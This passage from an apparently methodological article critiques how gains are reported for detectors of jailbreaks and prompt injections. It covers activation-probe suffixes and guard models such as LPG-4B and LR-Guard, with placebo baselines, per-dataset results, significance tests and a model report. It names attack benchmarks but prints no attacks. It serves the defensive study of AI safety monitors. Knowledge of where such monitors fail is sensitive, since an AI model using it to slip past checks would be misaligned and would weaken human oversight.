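| Length | Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
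| A/B | Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Intent | Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

David and Fomin conclude that the classification format improves the ranking, whatever the criterion. The A/B result supports this, but the length suffix also prompts for a classification, and it worsened the ranking on Llama.

### What a placebo controls for

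Any suffix gives the model more text to process and changes the position the probe reads from. The irrelevant suffix has both effects but contains no request to classify, so it serves as a control. Fomin likewise removed random directions as a control for removing the source directions.

On Llama, the placebo changed almost nothing, so the suffix's content must explain the 3.82-point gain. On Gemma, the placebo produced 1.29 of the 3.23 points, or 40%. Another measurement on Gemma suggests that adding text helps regardless of what it says. David and Fomin computed the average difference between harmful and benign activations across all but one attack source, then used it as a direction for ranking the remaining source's attacks. The AUC was 0.74 without a suffix and about 0.93 with any suffix.

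The placebo matters even more for probes that combine information from every token. These are the average gains over four such designs, calculated from the published AUCs at each model's main layer:

| Language model | Last token only, irrelevant | Last token only, intent | All tokens, irrelevant | All tokens, intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | +3.8 | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
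| Gemma-4-12B | +1.3 | +3.2 | +2.0 | +2.7 |

With the all-token designs, an irrelevant suffix stating a fact about the ocean did nearly as well as the intent suffix on Llama, and better on Qwen. David and Fomin conclude that the benefit carries over to these designs, since a suffix beat no suffix in 110 of 120 combinations. But that count includes the irrelevant suffix, which won 21 of its 24 comparisons, while the intent suffix won 23 of 24. The count is therefore good evidence that adding some text helps, but weak evidence for asking the model to classify. The intent suffix clearly did better at Gemma's other layer, where it gained about 1 point on average and the irrelevant suffix gained nothing.

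The right baseline therefore depends on the claim. An operator who only wants to know whether to add the intent suffix can compare it with no suffix, but showing why the suffix works requires comparing it with the placebo.

### What an average can hide

The neutral suffix changed Llama's average AUC by only −0.44 points, which looks like no effect. The results for each dataset are very different:

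| Dataset | No suffix | Neutral | Intent | Intent minus none | Intent minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 80.0 | 88.7 | 90.9 | +10.9 | +2.2 |
| HarmBench | 80.9 | 88.4 | 91.1 | +10.2 | +2.7 |
| Mosscap | 82.8 | 63.4 | 83.9 | +1.1 | +20.5 |
| Yanismiraoui | 89.2 | 85.9 | 94.0 | +4.8 | +8.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 91.7 | 94.3 | 96.1 | +4.4 | +1.8 |
| Qualifire | 92.3 | 95.2 | 95.3 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
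| Jayavibhav | 95.4 | 93.8 | 93.5 | −1.9 | −0.3 |
| SafeGuard | 97.1 | 96.1 | 97.7 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| AdvBench | 98.3 | 98.0 | 99.6 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| Mean | | | | +3.8 | +4.3 |
| Median | | | | +3.0 | +1.8 |

On Mosscap, the neutral suffix lowered the AUC from 83 to 63. Gains on Deepset, HarmBench and two other datasets almost offset this drop in the average. Without Mosscap, the suffix would have raised the average AUC by 1.9 points. The average over all nine datasets would badly mislead an operator worried about password extraction.

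The fall on Mosscap also distorts the comparison between the intent and neutral suffixes. The mean gain over the neutral suffix is 4.3 points, larger than the gain over no suffix, but more than half of it comes from Mosscap, where the intent suffix itself added only 1.1 points. The median gain, a better summary here, is 3.0 points over no suffix and 1.8 over the neutral suffix. On Deepset and HarmBench, where the intent suffix gained most, the neutral suffix alone produced about three-quarters or more of the gain.

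AUC can also hide large differences in recall. On Llama, the A/B and intent suffixes had nearly the same average AUC, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the intent suffix raised average recall by 19.6 points and the A/B suffix lowered it by 8.4. On AdvBench, the A/B suffix left AUC almost unchanged but reduced recall from 77.7% to 36.5%. David and Fomin therefore recommend naming the real classes, although they treat the size of this difference as uncertain.

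### Gains over a weak baseline

The gains tend to be largest where the baseline is weakest. Across the 27 combinations of language model and dataset, the correlation between the AUC without a suffix and the gain from the intent suffix is −0.78. David and Fomin point out that this is partly because an AUC can't exceed 100, which leaves high baselines less room to improve. AdvBench on Llama started at 98.3 and gained 1.3 of a possible 1.7 points, or 76%. Deepset gained more points but a smaller share of the possible gain, 10.9 of 20, or 55%.

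A low baseline may also be partly due to chance, such as an unfavourable offset between the probes for different folds. If so, a new measurement would tend to be higher even if the suffix had no effect.

Qwen's strong baseline only partly explains its small gain. Its average AUC without a suffix was 94.2, which left 5.8 points to gain, and the intent suffix added about 10% of them, compared with 37% for Llama and 39% for Gemma. David and Fomin note that Qwen ran in its thinking mode and Llama didn't, which may have contributed.

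Gains from different papers are hard to compare unless the baselines are similar. A gain of 4 points could mean a rise from 80 to 84 or from 95 to 99, so a report should always give the scores before and after.

### Are 27 results 27 pieces of evidence?

The intent suffix improved 22 of the 27 combinations, and David and Fomin report p < 0.001 from a sign test. That value is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.0015. Both values treat the 27 results as independent, although they come from only nine datasets. If something about HarmBench's requests makes the suffix helpful, HarmBench will probably gain on more than one language model. HarmBench and Deepset have two of the three largest gains on both Llama and Gemma.

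It is safer to average the three models' gains for each dataset and test the nine averages. All nine are positive, from 0.5 points on SafeGuard to 6.9 on HarmBench. The two-sided p-value is 0.004, the smallest possible with nine datasets, so this stricter test still supports the claim that the suffix usually helps these three models. The mean gain is 2.5 points, with a 95% interval over datasets of 0.9 to 4.2.

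The advantage over the neutral suffix is less certain. David and Fomin report that classification suffixes outperformed it in 38 of 52 comparisons (p = 0.0006). These comparisons are not independent, because they test the A/B and intent suffixes on the same 26 combinations against the same neutral scores. Each suffix alone outperformed the neutral one in 19 of 26 combinations, which gives a one-sided p of 0.014 before adjusting for repeated datasets.

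Averaged over the models, the gain from the intent suffix is again positive on all nine datasets, though it is only 0.1 points on WildJailbreak and 9.5 on Mosscap. The mean gain is 2.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 4.5 that includes zero because Mosscap's unusually large gain widens it. The results are also weak evidence that the suffix would produce a gain on a fourth language model, because on Qwen it beat the neutral suffix on only four of nine datasets.

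### More sources also mean more data

Adding a source to the training pool usually adds examples as well, so an improvement might come from variety or from volume. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, tried to separate the two with 13 hate-speech datasets. They trained each language model on the whole pool, on the single dataset that gave the best average, and on a sample of the pool matched in size to that dataset. These are macro-F1 scores averaged over 12 test sets, with the number of training tweets in brackets:

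| Language model | Whole pool | Size-matched sample of the pool | Best single dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeLMs | 70.7 (58,213) | 64.0 (1,146) | 61.0 (1,147) |
| BERTweet | 70.1 (58,213) | 68.6 (5,290) | 58.3 (5,291) |

For TimeLMs, the whole pool beat the best single dataset by 9.7 points, but the size-matched sample beat it by only 3.0. For BERTweet, matching the size only reduced the gain from 11.8 points to 10.3.

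Even the size-matched figures don't isolate the effect of variety, because every test set comes from one of the pooled datasets. Training on the pool exposes a model to tweets from all 12 test sources, whereas training on a single dataset exposes it to only one. For TimeLMs, the size-matched gain depends on one dataset, about prejudice against East Asians, on which the single-dataset model scored 9.8 and the size-matched model scored 49.3. Without that dataset, their averages are 65.7 and 65.4. The matched samples also contained equal numbers of hateful and other tweets, unlike the single datasets.

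A cleaner experiment would withhold the test source and keep the class balance fixed. The tester could train one classifier on 10,000 examples from source A and another on 5,000 from A and 5,000 from B. The difference between their scores on the test source would be the gain from replacing half of A's data with data from B. Adding B's 5,000 examples to all 10,000 from A would measure the combined effect of a new source and more data.

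### Rivals that trained on the benchmark

A comparison of guard models is hard to interpret when only some of them were trained on data from the test source. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) compare their guard model, LPG-4B, with rivals on outside benchmarks and mark any rival that was trained on data from the benchmark's source. On WildGuardTest, GuardReasoner-8B has a higher F1 than LPG-4B (89.2 compared with 84.1), but it is one of the marked models. The 5-point difference is therefore poor evidence about which model transfers better.

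The headline average that Li and colleagues report gives LPG-4B an advantage because its training data includes other examples from both benchmarks. LPG-4B averages 84.5% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for DynaGuard-8B. Nearly all of that lead comes from GuardSet-X, where LPG-4B is ahead by 15.2 points. It leads by 0.4 points on a modified version of DynaBench, which Li and colleagues describe as familiar to both models.

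Li and colleagues also tested the method more fairly by training a version on the same data without the internal reasoning steps. That version scored 68.1% on the modified DynaBench, compared with 72.2% for the full model. The 4.1-point difference can't come from unequal training data, but it was measured on a familiar benchmark, so it isn't a transfer gain.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, make the effect of exposure easy to see. They trained their guard model, LR-Guard, separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. The table gives F1 scores:

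| LR-Guard trained on | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 88.00 | 82.91 | 70.38 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.28 | 88.87 | 69.25 |
| ToxicChat | 79.36 | 73.80 | 83.69 |

On ToxicChat, the LR-Guard version trained on ToxicChat scores 13 to 14 points higher than the other versions. LatentGuard-8B, a competing model whose training data covers all three sources, scores 81.18, which is 2.5 points below that version and at least 10.8 above the others. Islam and colleagues compare LatentGuard-8B with the version trained on ToxicChat, which is fairer because both models were trained on that source.

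The paper also compares LR-Guard with ARBITER, its teacher model, using versions trained on the same dataset. LR-Guard did better in four of the six tests on unfamiliar datasets, but its losses were larger than its typical wins, and on average it scored 0.02 points lower than ARBITER. It is accurate to report that LR-Guard did better in most settings, but wrong to conclude that it transfers better overall.

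### The best of many attempts

Someone who tries many configurations and reports the best one will probably find a gain even if none of them helps. Suppose seven useless suffixes each change the average AUC by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the seven will show a gain of about 2 points on average.

Choosing the best probe configuration separately for each withheld source inflates accuracy more than choosing one configuration for all sources. Fomin's standard probe averages 80.6% accuracy over the 17 withheld sources. None of its seven combinations of layer and token position averages more than 81.4%, but using each source's labels to choose the best combination for that source would raise the average to 85.8%.

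David and Fomin partly avoid the problem for their all-token probes by reporting the average gain over five suffixes alongside the best one. For the last-token probe, the intent suffix has the highest average gain of the seven suffixes on Llama, so its gain of 3.82 points may be slightly too high. Nested selection, which uses eight datasets to choose a suffix for the ninth, would correct for this. Among the neutral, A/B and intent suffixes, it selects intent every time, apart from one tie with A/B. The resulting gain would be at least 3.6 points, so choosing among these three hardly inflates the result.

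### The share of the gap closed

A gain is easier to judge next to the transfer gap it was meant to reduce. Let W be the score on withheld sources and R the random-split score. The share of the gap closed is

(W_new − W_old) / (R_old − W_old)

Fomin's Llama probe has a W of 0.912 and an R of 0.996, so a new method that raised W to 0.930 would close 0.018 of the 0.084 gap, or 21%. If a placebo had already raised W to 0.920, the method would close only 0.010 of the remaining 0.076, or 13%.

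The formula should use the old random-split score because a new method can shrink the gap by lowering the new one. If the random-split score R fell from 0.996 to 0.960 while the withheld-source score W stayed at 0.912, the gap would shrink by 43% with no improvement on withheld sources. A report should still give the new random-split score so that readers can see whether the method reduces performance on familiar data.

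All the scores must use the same metric and, ideally, the same examples. The suffix's 3.82-point gain can't meaningfully be divided by Fomin's 8.4-point gap to say that it closed 45% of the gap, because the 3.82 is an average of AUCs against the shared benign pool and the 8.4 comes from a single AUC over all sources. The ratio is also not much use when the gap is small. SafeGuard's gap is only 1.2 points of accuracy, so a gain of 0.6 points would close half of it.

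### A filled-in report

The table applies these checks to the intent suffix on Llama-3.1-8B with the last-token probe. Intervals and averages not in the original paper are calculated from its published scores.

| What to report | Entry for the intent suffix |
|---|---|
| Sources and lineage | 13 public datasets, nine of them containing attacks. AdvBench and HarmBench hold similar plain requests. The report should also say whether duplicates across the benign datasets remain |
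| What the test withheld | One whole dataset at a time, with the same benign pool throughout |
| Tuning data | Layer 31 and one regularisation setting for every fold. The suffixes' scores come from the withheld datasets, so choosing the best suffix by those scores uses test data |
| Score before and after | Average AUC 89.7 without a suffix, 93.6 with it |
| Gain on each source | From −1.9 points (Jayavibhav) to +10.9 (Deepset), positive on eight of nine |
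| Trivial baseline | Irrelevant suffix: −0.14 points. Neutral suffix: −0.44 on average, but −19.4 on Mosscap |
| Low false-positive rate | Average recall rises from 30.9% to 50.5% at 1% false positives, with the threshold set on the shared pool |
| False-positive rate at a fixed threshold | Still needed, with and without the suffix |
| Interval over sources | 0.5 to 7.1 points for the mean gain. For one new source, −6.7 to +14.3 |
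| Configurations tried | Seven suffixes on each of three models with the last-token probe, and another 120 combinations with all-token probes |
| Share of the gap closed | Needs a random-split AUC against the same benign pool |

The interval for a new source includes large losses, so even a clear average gain is no promise that the suffix will help on a particular service. The wording of a claim should reflect this:

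| Wording the data support | Wording they do not support |
|---|---|
| "On Llama-3.1-8B, the intent suffix raised AUC by an average of 3.8 points over nine withheld datasets." | "The suffix improves detection of unseen attacks by 3.8 points." |
| "The median gain over a neutral suffix was 1.8 points on Llama, and the intent suffix lost to it on five of nine datasets on Qwen." | "Asking a model to classify a prompt improves any probe." |
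| "With all-token probes, unrelated text gave most of the gain on Llama and Gemma at their main layers." | "The benefit of classification holds across probe designs." |
| "Averaged over three models, all nine datasets gained." | "The suffix succeeded in 22 of 27 independent tests." |
| "The neutral suffix had little effect on the average but lowered Mosscap's AUC by 19 points." | "The neutral suffix had no effect." |
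| "LR-Guard beat its teacher in four of six tests on unfamiliar datasets, with an average difference near zero." | "LR-Guard transfers better than its teacher." |
| "The new method raised withheld AUC from 0.912 to 0.930, closing 21% of the gap to the random split." | "The new method removes a fifth of the classifier's reliance on shortcuts." |
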